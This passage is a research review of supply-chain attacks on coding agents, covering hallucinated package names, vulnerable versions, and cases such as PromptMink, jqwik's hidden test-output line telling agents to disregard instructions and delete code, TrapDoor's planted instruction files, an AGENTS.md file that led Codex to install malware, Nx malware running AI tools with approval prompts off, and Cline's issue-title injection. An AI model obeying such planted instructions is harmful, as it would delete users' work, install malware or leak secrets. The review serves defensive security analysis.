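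The dummy package makes this much better evidence than a raw download count, but it corrects only for systems that fetch any new package regardless of its name. It can't correct for repeated automated builds or for people who guessed the shorter name themselves. Some people may also have copied the name from others. Aikido reports that Alibaba had copied the invented name, and one such mistake in a public project can produce many downloads even if no model suggests the name again. For another package that models had recommended, Aikido suggests that the remaining downloads could come from AI advice, outdated documentation or other packages that depend on it.

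Lanyado's test shows that a package name invented by models can attract many real installations, but it is very little evidence about agents. In early 2024, most developers who used a model for coding copied its suggestions and ran the commands themselves, so people and ordinary build systems must account for most of the 30,000 installations.

Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a case from January 2026 in which 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to install an npm package that did not exist. A language model had made up the name, and nobody had ever registered it. People had copied skill files (written procedures for agents) from one repository to another, and somebody had translated one into Japanese, apparently without anyone checking that the package existed. Eriksen registered the name on January 14, before an attacker could,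 and the empty package began to receive downloads.

The errors in most of the 237 repositories probably come from one invented command that people kept copying. When a model invents a package name in conversation, an attacker can profit only if the model repeats the mistake. Once the name is in a skill file, every agent that follows the file will request that package, including agents whose own models would never have invented the name. Better models therefore don't automatically eliminate this kind of error, because the agent gets the name from guidance it has good reason to trust and may never need to recall a package name itself.

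Eriksen writes that some agents were trying to install the package. That is plausible, since the files were instructions for agents, but the download count doesn't prove it. Logs from the agents would be better evidence, as would a harmless package that reported what kind of program had installed it, much as Tschacher's packages reported on the machines where they ran.

The skill files in Eriksen's case spread a bad package name by accident, but an attacker can do this on purpose. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that a malicious skill can steer several open models toward a package of the attacker's choice during ordinary coding tasks. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates for attacks using agent instruction files across 8 agent frameworks and 13 models.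 Existing detectors either missed most of the malicious files or raised many false alarms.

### Real packages with known flaws

An agent can choose a package that exists and that the developer needs, but pick a version with a known vulnerability. To study this, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, collected 117,062 dependency changes from pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Agents wrote 33,596 of the pull requests and people wrote 6,618.

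The headline percentages cover only added or updated dependencies, not all 117,062 changes. Agents added or updated 37,574 dependencies, and 924 (2.46%) had a vulnerability that was already public when the agent opened the pull request. People added or updated 40,110, of which 659 (1.64%) were vulnerable. A safe version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of the people's.

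The agents' mistakes were harder to repair than people's. The nearest safe version was a new major release, which can break the code that uses it, in 36.8% of cases for agents and 12.9% for people. This suggests that agents often chose quite old versions, perhaps because they recalled version numbers from training data instead of checking the registry for the latest one. If so, a lookup would help much more here than it does with invented names, because an attacker can't easily make an old version of a legitimate package look new.

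Agents' choices introduced 290 critical vulnerabilities and people's choices introduced 305, almost the same rate per dependency. The agents' excess vulnerabilities were mainly rated moderate or high.

Singla and colleagues also compared the number of flaws each group fixed with the number it introduced. Agents fixed 826 and introduced 924, a net increase of 98 flaws, while people fixed 1,975 and introduced 659, a net reduction of 1,316. However, the two groups were probably doing different work. People's pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each and agents' fewer than two, so people may have done more of the bulk maintenance aimed at removing known flaws. The researchers warn that they don't know whether the tasks were comparable, and offer the human figures only as context.

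The difference between 2.46% and 1.64% could have the same cause. Researchers would need to give people and agents the same tasks to separate the agent's judgment from the effect of the job it was given, and the benchmark that Singla and colleagues propose would roughly allow this. A known vulnerability also differs from malware. It is usually a mistake by the package's developers, and it does harm only if the program uses the affected code and an attacker finds a way to reach it.

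## Case reports of package text written for agents

The invented names and outdated versions in the last section were mostly models' own mistakes. Since late 2025, people have also written text meant to make agents install a package, delete files or hand over secrets. Four cases are documented well enough to examine closely.

In the PromptMink campaign, attackers published packages with enthusiastic documentation, and at least two AI agents seem to have adopted one. The maintainer of jqwik published a command to delete work, and the only agent whose reaction anyone has described refused it. The attackers behind TrapDoor used packages to plant agent instruction files, but nobody has identified an agent that obeyed one. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported stopping an agent that was obeying a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. Of the four cases, this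 is the only one in which anyone caught an agent following a planted instruction outside a test, and the instruction wasn't in a package.

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. They scan whole registries and monitor customers' machines, so they find things nobody else would, but they also benefit when a threat sounds new and serious. The code and files they recovered are generally better evidence than the companies' explanations of whom the attackers hoped to fool.

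### Documentation as bait

The security company ReversingLabs gave the name PromptMink to a family of malware that steals secrets from developers' machines, and to the campaign that spread it. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes how the attackers published packages in two layers, mainly on npm. An outer package offers functions for cryptocurrency projects and contains no malicious code. It lists many dependencies, most of them popular and legitimate, but a few belong to the inner layer and contain the malware.

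This arrangement made it easy for the attackers to replace removed packages. ReversingLabs began detecting one inner package on September 25, 2025, and npm removed it on October 7. The attackers published identical code under a new name the same day, then updated an outer package to depend on it. On November 20, just as another security company published a report on part of the campaign, they swapped the malicious dependency in a different outer package. The outer packages could keep building a reputation throughout.

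Pezo counts more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. These figures measure the attackers' effort, not how many people installed the packages. Attackers who replace a package whenever a registry removes it will raise the count without necessarily reaching anyone new.

Early versions of the malware searched the project's folder for configuration files, where developers often keep keys. By March 2026, the malware could copy entire projects and give the attackers remote access to the machine. The attackers also moved the malicious code from readable source files into compiled programs, which are much harder for a person or a language model to inspect.

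None of this requires a coding agent, and Pezo accepts that the underlying trick is old. Pezo still suspects that agents were the real targets, because the attackers published so many packages, each with a README full of praise for how well the package worked. The idea is that an agent searching for a package would find one that seemed perfect for its task.

The READMEs are weak evidence that the attackers were writing for coding agents. The attackers seem to have produced the packages with a language model, and one README still contained the model's question about whether to obfuscate the README too. Models tend to write enthusiastic documentation, so a boastful README doesn't show that it was written to influence another model. Human developers also like packages whose descriptions match exactly what they need.

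Still, if attackers do write documentation to attract agents, it will be harder to filter than an indirect prompt injection, because a README that praises its own package contains no command for a filter to catch and reads much like the README of a good package. Pezo also points out that attackers can test a lure on a model before they publish it. They can use the same models as the developers they are targeting, whereas they usually can't rehearse on a human victim. This is a good reason to expect more attacks of this kind, though it doesn't show that the attackers behind PromptMink ran any such tests.

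### Did PromptMink fool agents more than people?

Pezo writes that the packages "have been more successful in tricking LLM coding agents than humans". The evidence is two known adoptions of the same outer package, a toolkit for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain.

ReversingLabs found the first in January 2026 on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work. A bot called Zora announced that it had created a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke) and later commented that the toolkit had a function it needed. The second was in openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous trading agent that a developer seems to have built for a hackathon. A commit (a recorded set of code changes) added the toolkit to that project on February 28, 2026, and listed Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, as co-author.

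To compare agents with people, one would need something like the ratio

$$R = \frac{a/A}{h/H}$$

where $a$ is the number of times agents adopted the packages, $A$ is the number of times agents could have adopted them, and $h$ and $H$ are the same numbers for people. Agents are easier to fool if $R$ is greater than 1. The two cases tell us that $a$ is probably at least 2, and nothing about the other three numbers.

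The way ReversingLabs found the cases also made adoptions by agents more likely to turn up. Moltbook is a site for agents, so any adoption found there was going to involve one. The only other case is the hackathon project. If agents help with, say, 70% of new cryptocurrency projects, a single adoption would have a 70% chance of involving an agent even if agents and people were equally easy to fool. A person who installed the toolkit in a private project would have left no public trace.

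It isn't clear that the model chose the toolkit, even in the hackathon project. The co-author line shows that Claude Opus took part in the commit, but the developer could have asked for the toolkit by name. The Moltbook comment is better evidence of choice because the bot gave a reason, although a model's later explanation of its actions is not reliable. Two agents adopted a malicious toolkit, but the claim that agents were easier to fool than people has almost no support.

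The headline of Pezo's article is also a little misleading. The commit added the outer package, which contained no malware, and the package manager then fetched the malicious inner package. An agent could have read every line of the package it was adding and found nothing wrong. To find the malware, it would have had to inspect the indirect dependencies, which people rarely do either.

Pezo writes that the trading agent then ran the malicious code, which gave the attackers access to its user's wallets and funds. Pezo does not describe a particular theft here.

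ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. It cites the attackers' hosting service, the naming of the addresses that received stolen data, their interest in cryptocurrency, and their patience in developing one package for six months. The packages also overlap with those of other campaigns that researchers have tied to North Korean groups. Many thieves are interested in cryptocurrency and use popular hosting services, so the address names and the overlapping packages are the strongest evidence. But the malware doesn't seem to descend from any of the group's three well-documented malware families. Pezo thinks the group developed it from scratch with language models. The attribution is plausible, but it is based on resemblance, and ReversingLabs says only that the evidence "strongly" suggests it.

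### A command in the test output

jqwik is a library for property-based testing, in which a developer states a rule that a program should always satisfy and the library generates many inputs to look for one that violates it. Its maintainer, Johannes Link, released version 1.10.0 on Maven Central on May 25, 2026. In that version, every test run printed an extra line with a command for AI agents to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code.

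The line was a command to delete the developer's work. It vanished from an interactive terminal before a developer watching the tests run could read it, but it remained in saved logs and in the output that coding agents capture. In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), Link writes that he added the vanishing effect because he didn't want to see the line himself.

Accounts differ on how openly Link did this. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that the original release notes did not mention the hidden behavior. Link replies that he warned from the start, in the notes and the user guide, that the project was not for AI coding agents. Both can be true, since a warning against using agents does not disclose that the library would give them instructions to delete things. Link says he documented the mechanism explicitly after the first complaint.

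Link also left the change visible to anyone reading the source code. It was on GitHub from May 23, in a method whose name indicated that it printed a message for coding agents, and he mentioned it on Mastodon after the release. But few people read the source of a minor update to a testing library.

A Java developer, Ramon Batllet, reported the line two days after the release. According to Snyk's timeline, he noticed it in build logs after an automated update, while Link recalls a report that a coding bot had detected it. Snyk also says that Claude Code flagged the line on the first test run, refused to act on it and traced it to the library. The agent may well have made the discovery, but it is unclear from these accounts who noticed the line first.

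### Link's reasons and the objections

Link barred AI-generated contributions to jqwik in 2023, later added a file to the project declaring his opposition to generative AI, and strengthened the wording of both in 2026. He considers large-scale generative AI fundamentally unethical. According to TechSpot, he has previously written about its energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and unresolved questions about intellectual property. He also believes that AI companies have destroyed the open sharing of software that projects like his depend on.

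He calls the line an act of self-defense, meant to tell people who use coding agents that not everyone approves. He says he never meant the command to work, because he was sure that every commercial agent could detect such a primitive injection. He also says there is no evidence that it ever worked.

Batllet complained that the command was as destructive as possible, with no way to opt out and no suggestion that the agent warn the user first. Batllet did not object to Link's opposition to AI, but argued that the harm would fall on the human whose work the agent deleted, since the agent has no interests of its own. TechSpot also quotes HD Moore, head of the security company runZero, who said the release "just seems mean" because it hid the message and endangered tests that users had written. Nobody has reported a case of the line actually deleting tests, though Moore's comment could be read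 as saying that it had.

Some people sided with Link. OSnews scorned the complaint and called Batllet's GitHub posts excruciatingly long and AI-generated. Link told reporters that he was receiving threats and would not comment further until he had spoken to a lawyer.

Link's defense depends on how well other people's software works. Anyone can connect any model to a test runner, including a small model with a homemade harness, and Link was guessing that every model would recognize the command. If he was certain that no agent would obey, he could have made his point with a harmless sentence. A harmless sentence would have attracted far less attention, and Link writes that he "fully achieved" his mission, but that means he risked his users' files for publicity.

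Version 1.10.1, released soon afterward, makes the vanishing effect optional and replaces the command to delete work with one telling agents not to use jqwik and to ignore its test results. Snyk calls this softer and non-destructive. That is true for files, but an agent that ignored test results might hand over broken code, and the user would probably take longer to notice that than missing tests.

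The only detailed report of an agent's reaction describes a refusal by Claude Code. One refusal is little evidence of how other agents would react, or even of how often Claude Code would refuse. The lack of reported deletions is somewhat stronger evidence, because the case got a lot of publicity and a developer whose agent had deleted their tests would have had good reason to report it. Agents probably didn't obey the line often, although many projects may never have run version 1.10.0 where an agent could see the output.

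### Why the usual checks had nothing to report

Malware scanners look for suspicious behavior in code, such as contacting an unfamiliar server, reading credentials or running during installation. The jqwik release only printed a sentence, which test libraries do all the time, and the sentence did no harm unless a program reading the output treated it as a command. In the 2022 protest releases, the harmful behavior was in the packages' own code, so a scanner had a chance of detecting it.

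Provenance would not have helped either, since Link published the change himself through the project's normal release process. Snyk adds that the case doesn't fit the criteria for the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because the behavior was deliberate and not a defect. Tools that look for CVE entries would therefore not have alerted developers.

Snyk lists questions that the case left open, including how registries such as Maven Central should handle hostile text in a legitimate release and whether an agent's vendor would be liable if the agent carried out the command for a paying customer. A registry that banned such text would need to distinguish it from the skills and usage notes that honest maintainers now write for agents. The original command would be easy to classify as hostile, but a rule that also covered "do not use this library with AI agents" would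 forbid maintainers from stating a preference.

Other package authors have written text to mislead AI systems that review packages for malware. But the security company Socket says conventional scanning methods still work on such packages, according to WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary*.

### Instruction files planted by packages

Socket reported in May 2026 that a campaign it called TrapDoor was planting agent instruction files on developers' machines. The harness loads such a file again in each new session, whereas a line in a test log reaches an agent only while the log is in its context.

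Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* lists 384 versions of 34 malicious packages, with 21 packages on npm, seven on PyPI and six on crates.io. (The summary gives 335 versions for npm, but the counts for individual npm packages add up to 368, the number needed to reach 384.) The packages posed as tools for cryptocurrency and AI developers, and several claimed to check the security of wallets and credentials.

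Most of TrapDoor was ordinary malware. The npm packages ran code during installation, the Python packages ran it on import, and the Rust packages ran it when a developer compiled a project. The code looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Of the 34 packages, only npm packages planted agent instruction files, and The Hacker News quotes Socket as attributing this to "several" of them.

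The files were a CLAUDE.md, for Claude Code, and a .cursorrules, for the code editor Cursor. They contained instructions that a person opening the files would not see. An agent that followed the instructions would run a fake security scan that collected secrets and sent them to the attackers.

Sources disagree about when the campaign began. The Hacker News dates the earliest activity to 8:20 p.m. UTC on May 22, while Phoenix Security found a package version from May 19. If Phoenix Security is right, the first packages were available for about five days before Socket's report of May 24, rather than two. The difference matters less for agents, because Phoenix Security divides the npm packages into two groups and associates the planted files with the second, which began on May 22. The 11 packages from May 19 to 21 were already stealing credentials, but apparently without involving an agent.

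Attackers also tried to get instruction files into projects without using a registry. They opened pull requests on at least six well-known AI projects, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and OpenHands, to add a .cursorrules file that supposedly set out development standards. GitHub marked the files as containing hidden text. Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether projects would accept such files as routine contributions. Phoenix Security warns that a merged file could reach anyone who later copied the project and opened it with an agent, even if they had never installed a malicious package.

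### Whether any agent obeyed TrapDoor

The attackers behind TrapDoor certainly had agents in mind. Phoenix Security found a document on their website that called the operation a "Universal AI Agent Extraction Framework". It set out stages for detecting what an agent could do, extracting data and spreading further, and had a section on presenting theft as something harmless, such as a security audit. This is much stronger evidence of intent than PromptMink's boastful READMEs. But it doesn't show that the plan worked, and none of these accounts identifies an agent that ran the false scan.

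Some descriptions of the case do not make this distinction. OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the exploitation of the assistants and the resulting harm as having happened. Phoenix Security marks exploitation of the campaign as "confirmed", which could easily refer to the packages' ordinary thefts. Socket's statements, as quoted by The Hacker News, are more careful, describing what the packages do and what the attackers were likely testing.

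It would be hard to tell from the damage alone whether an agent had followed a planted instruction file. By the time a package had planted the file, its own code was already running with the user's privileges and searching for the same kinds of secrets, so the install script would be enough to explain a developer's stolen cloud credentials. An agent's help would matter to the attackers mainly afterward, if the file survived the removal of the package or was copied with the project to somebody else's machine.

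The best evidence would be session logs from an infected machine that show the agent reading the file and starting the scan. The attackers may also have some data. In *npm Malware Cluster Uses Hidden README Payloads to Trigger Credential Theft*, inf0stache analyzed npm packages tied to the same GitHub account and found that the malware reports back on which methods of spreading succeeded. These reports might not show whether an agent followed the instructions, since "succeeded" could mean only that the malware wrote an instruction file.

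### An instruction file that sent an agent to npm

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, provides the most direct evidence that a planted instruction can work on an agent in ordinary use. It describes a coding agent that tried to install a known malicious npm package during a session on a customer's machine. The company's software stopped the installation before any code ran. Investigators then traced the command to a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder.

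Codex, Cursor and several other agents read AGENTS.md, a common format for agent instruction files. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that since September 2026 Claude Code has also read it when there is no CLAUDE.md. The agent had started its session in the Downloads folder, so it loaded the file as standing guidance.

The AGENTS.md file described in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a section near the end contained instructions for Codex to change its own settings and install a malicious npm package. The changed settings would have applied to later sessions in every folder. The npm registry only supplied the malware. The attacker didn't need to make the package attractive or give it a misleading name, because the agent got the name from a file it was designed to trust.

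Forever Security could not determine how the file got there. It built a web page that saves such a file to a visitor's Downloads folder without a click, so the file could have arrived that way. According to Marc David, the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and received a harmless version of the file. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved it without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked for permission. The subtitle of Forever Security's article says that attackers "are dropping" instructions from the web, but the evidence from the customer's machine does not establish this.

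The company also ran the attackers' file in an isolated virtual machine, where Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless program in place of the malware, and the real package ran once. Codex had to follow the same file either way, so the 90% is still a fair measure of how often it obeyed, but it doesn't measure how much damage the package did.

That damage is hard to estimate. Marc David reports that the package belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file used a program found on Macs. The attackers may have combined an instruction file for one system with a package for another. The damage presumably also depends on the agent's approval settings. With its default settings for local use, Codex would have had to ask before changing settings outside the workspace, so a user who read the request carefully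 could have refused.

In a separate test, Forever Security found Claude Code harder to fool than Codex. The company wrote the test file itself, aiming to steal a login token, and the attack succeeded in about half of the attempts. The two agents can't be ranked by these success rates, because the tests used different files and had different goals.

The figures on how many people are exposed are harder to interpret. Forever Security states that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but it also reports in the same article that half of the companies it measured had employees using these agents at all. Both could be true only if nearly every company that uses agents has someone who runs them in Downloads. That is possible, since one employee is enough for a company to count, but the figures then give little indication of how often individual developers do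 this. Forever Security also sells monitoring for AI agents, and both Cornelißen and Marc David point out that nobody has independently checked its figures.

The block on the customer's machine worked because the package was already on a list of known malware. Forever Security says the campaign behind it had gone unnoticed for about two years before researchers documented it. During that time, the same check would have allowed the installation.

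## Case reports of hijacked packages that reached agents' tools and settings

The planted text described in the last section could do harm only if an agent obeyed it. In most of the attacks below, ordinary malicious code ran first, usually because somebody had installed a hijacked release of a legitimate package. That code then used a coding agent as a tool, changed the agent's settings or stole its credentials.

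Companies that sell protection wrote most of these reports too, and they have an incentive to make the damage look large. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), for instance, appears under a banner inviting victims of supply chain attacks to call the sales team. Anyone can check a list of malicious packages against a registry's records, but figures for victims often come from data that only the company holds. In three cases, the developers of the affected software also published their own accounts, though they have an incentive to make the damage look small.

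### Nx and the victim's own agent

On August 26, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of several npm packages from Nx, a JavaScript build system whose packages have about 6 million weekly installs. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the maintainers' post-mortem, traces the attack to an automated check of pull request titles that let an outsider run commands with the project's permissions. The attacker used this access to start the publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent out the project's npm token.

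Strumpflohner writes that the publishing process "itself wasn't breached". That is generous, because although the malicious releases bypassed the process, the attacker got the token by running a script inside it. The releases had no provenance, so the maintainers could tell that somebody had published them from elsewhere. This didn't protect users, because npm also installs packages without provenance. The maintainers put the exposure at four hours, while *s1ngularity*, an analysis by Kurmi (2025) from the security company StepSecurity, puts it at just over five.

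During installation, the malware collected GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started any it found with approval prompts switched off. It prompted them to list files that might be worth stealing, then published everything in a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and data theft.

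According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the attack exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 distinct secrets that researchers verified. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories. In a second round, someone used stolen tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. This second round probably did the most damage, and it didn't require an agent.

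### What the agents found for the attacker

Wiz collected data on more than a thousand of the victims, which shows in detail how well the agents served the attacker. About half of the victims had at least one of the three tools. Some tools had no credit or working login, and some copies of Claude Code first required the user to approve the mode that skips permission prompts. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests that reached it. Gemini's default limits on which folders it can read stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

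The malware stole more than 20,000 files from 225 users this way, but Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in them. That is roughly one in twenty of the 2,000 or so secrets leaked in total, though the two figures may cover somewhat different groups of victims. Conventional code that looks in the usual places found nearly all of the leaked secrets.

Wiz thinks using an agent gives an attacker flexibility and perhaps a way around detection, but also means more can go wrong. These results are for models from August 2025. A current agent would presumably search much better, but it is harder to guess whether it would refuse more often. The attacker reworded the request twice while the packages were live, and Wiz links one of the new wordings to more refusals, so the refusal rate depends on the wording as well as the model.

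### Settings that run code when a project opens

Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm from the spring of 2026, spread much as the first Shai-Hulud worm had, but it also changed the settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. Claude Code can run a command whenever a session starts, and VS Code can run one when the user opens a folder. These features have legitimate uses, such as preparing a project's tools, but the worm used them to run itself again. Hive Security warns that deleting the infected package therefore did not remove the malware.

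TrapDoor's planted instruction files worked only if a model followed them. But the harness runs a startup command without involving the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would give no protection against it. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes attackers as having shifted "from hiding from AI tools to running inside them". This is accurate for the harness, but it could easily be misread to mean that the worm had manipulated a model through prompt injection.

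OpenSourceMalware documents a first wave of four packages. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* links the worm to a group called TeamPCP and describes a wave from May 11 that compromised over 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including some from TanStack and the AI company Mistral. Hive Security counted 639 malicious versions of 323 npm packages in another wave on May 19.

daily.dev reports that the worm's operators created over 2,700 GitHub repositories with stolen tokens. This is better evidence of harm than a count of packages, because each repository required a token that worked. It isn't a count of victims, since one token can create many repositories.

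A closely related worm, Miasma, followed in June and also spread through npm, where a wave on June 3 compromised 57 packages. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a parallel attack that skipped the registry and put the malware in more than 120 GitHub repositories. One commit added six files to a project. One file contained the malware, and the other five got developer tools to run it: Claude Code, Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent), Cursor, VS Code and npm's test command.

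Other infected repositories used Composer and Bundler, the package managers for PHP and Ruby, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*. Miasma could therefore start through seven tools, only three of which are AI products. Many developer tools run commands they find in a project's own files. Coding agents have added more such tools, but they didn't create this weakness. Most of the tools that run commands when a folder opens first ask whether the user trusts the folder, though SafeDep thinks developers click through the prompt without reading it.

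The figure of 120 counts repositories that carried the files. Visitors were harmed only if they copied a repository and opened or used it with one of these tools. The CyberSec Guru describes an automated purge on GitHub on June 3 that took 105 seconds. The purge couldn't affect copies that developers had already downloaded.

On August 4, 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a family of npm packages, and used it to spread a worm with a conventional install script. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports that the worm also added files to every branch it could reach, including settings files for Claude Code and VS Code.

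### An unauthorized release of Cline

Cline is a coding agent available as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, 2026, somebody used a stolen npm token to publish a new version of the command-line program. An install script added to that version put another agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident did not affect the editor extensions.

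Cline wrote in its post-mortem, quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem* (2026), that the rest of the package was identical to the previous release and that "No malicious code was delivered."

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) starts its account on December 21, 2025, when Cline's maintainers set up an automated assistant, running on Claude, to sort new GitHub issues. Its prompt included each issue's title, so anyone who opened an issue could give the assistant instructions. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1 and sent three more messages, but got no answer. Cline fixed it on February 9, about half an hour after Khan described it publicly.

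By then somebody else had found the public repository where Khan had tested the flaw. On January 28 they opened an issue on Cline's own repository, with a title copied from the tests. The title contained an instruction for the assistant to install a package whose install script would run the attacker's code on Cline's build system. Bargury concludes that the attacker then obtained the npm token by tampering with a cache that the release process used, much as in the Ultralytics attack. The registry was involved only in the last step, when it delivered the result to Cline's users as an official release.

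The two accounts agree about what was in the package. Bargury also found the program itself unchanged and regards OpenClaw as legitimate software. But Cline rated the incident low in severity based on what the release did, while Bargury writes that "this is as high as it gets", because the holder of the token could have sent any code to everyone who installed the program.

Cline's rating is a reasonable measure of the harm to users, but a poor measure of how well Cline had protected its releases. The phrase "no malicious code" is also a little too reassuring, since users ended up with an agent they hadn't asked for on their machines.

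A public archive of GitHub activity preserves the issue's title and the dates in Bargury's account, but the steps from the issue to the token are partly inference because the attacker had deleted pages that held part of the code. Bargury also writes that Cline "knew" about the flaw from January 1, but the unanswered messages show only that Khan had tried to tell Cline.

Bargury thinks the release was probably a demonstration by a bug hunter, because the same account had just probed a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for bug hunters to test. That would explain the harmless payload. But it would be a strange demonstration, since it went to real users eight days after Cline had fixed the flaw. It worked because the stolen token was still valid after the fix. Cline later revoked the token and updated its publishing process to support short-lived credentials.

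### Skills that turned malicious

Marketplaces for agent skills work much like package registries, and Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who used both in July 2026. The attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and listed them under a similar name on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. The copies contained nothing malicious when they appeared on July 5, but on July 11 the attacker added setup instructions directing agents to download and run a credential stealer. By August 2, the install counters for this family of skills totaled more than 1.7 million.

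Zenity Labs warns that these are not unique users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. Several skills in the family had counters near 300,000. If people usually installed the whole family at once, the number of separate installs would be closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million, and automated systems may account for many of those. People who installed a skill also may not have followed its setup instructions. The counters therefore don't support the headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The article also reports that Zenity Labs found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and that about 30% of the dangerous ones delivered malware.

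The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI with a similar credential stealer. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, whereas the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. The comparison is useful because the attacker and goal were the same, but the packages contained a malicious program for scanners to find, while the skills contained written instructions for fetching one. PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until July 26, so quick detection may not have prevented every installation.

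Skill directories use scanners, with mixed results. OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026) describes TrojanPony, a campaign that began in July and had infected almost 500 repositories by December 1. Its counterfeit skill works like the original but also installs password-stealing malware on Windows. On November 29, a well-known directory still listed an infected copy, with three green ticks from scanners.

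### Secrets in agents' settings and records

Malware can steal a developer's credentials without using an agent. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes a recent example. The attackers hijacked packages that give agents a memory, but their malware targeted ordinary things, such as credentials for cloud services, registries and source code.

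Agents give malware more to find. *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that Shai-Hulud now searched 469 places for credentials, including the configuration of AI tools. In the Nx attack, most of the working secrets in the files that agents picked out were for AI services and cloud platforms. A stolen key for an AI service is much like any other stolen key, except that it lets the attacker run models at the victim's expense.

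Agents also keep session records, which can contain credentials that nobody meant to store. An attack on Cursor in October 2026 started from such records. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the company shared some of them with Fireworks, which trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the access key, and an attacker copied the records. Credentials in a few of them let the attacker into several of Cursor's internal tools, which held more credentials. The attacker used one of those to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace with a malicious copy.

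Cursor's *Security notice* dates the exposure from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on October 29, about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received the malicious copy. They had little reason to suspect it, because it had the right name and came from the marketplace they normally used. The attacker changed only Cursor's cached copies. Open VSX, the public registry that supplies the marketplace, never had the malware, so a routine comparison of the cached copies with Open VSX would have revealed the change.

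The malicious extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the machine. This failed on most machines because the code contained errors and lacked administrator rights. It still sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names of environment variables but not their values. Cursor's first notice listed one affected version of the extension, and its update two weeks later listed two.

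By Cursor's count, the session records exposed API credentials for fewer than 0.01% of its customers, but the attacker used those credentials to reach the marketplace.

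## Controlled tests of agents installing packages

The case reports give little idea of how often a coding agent would install a bad package, because nobody counts the agents that came across one and didn't install it. In a controlled test, researchers expose the agent to a bad package and can count both outcomes. The most complete test of this kind is by Bagmar and Saraf, who collected their data in June 2026.

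They conclude that agents are much better at catching bad names than bad sources, and that the harness matters as much as the model. Both conclusions are roughly right, but the first hides large differences between agents, and their explanation for the second is shaky.

### How the tests worked

The attacker in these tests can edit a project's files, such as its README, dependency list or build files, but has no access to the agent or the developer's machine. Each test uses a small working Python project in which one such edit steers the agent toward an install it shouldn't make. The edit breaks one of three conditions for a secure install: the package must come from an authentic source, have the intended name and be a safe version. An agent could check all three without reading any of the package's code.

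The twelve scenarios fall into five classes by where the problem lies: the package's name (six scenarios), its source (three), its version (one), the package manager's configuration (one) or a program's output (one). The untrusted registry scenario has a local and an external variant, so there are thirteen sets of results.

Bagmar and Saraf tested nine pairings of harness and model. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GitHub's Copilot CLI with the same Opus and Sonnet models, and Codex with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini. The ninth pairing was Cursor on its automatic setting, which chooses a model for each request. Every agent got the same request to set up the project, which didn't mention security. Five of the scenarios used ten different packages with three runs each, or 30 runs per pairing. The others ran a single project ten times.

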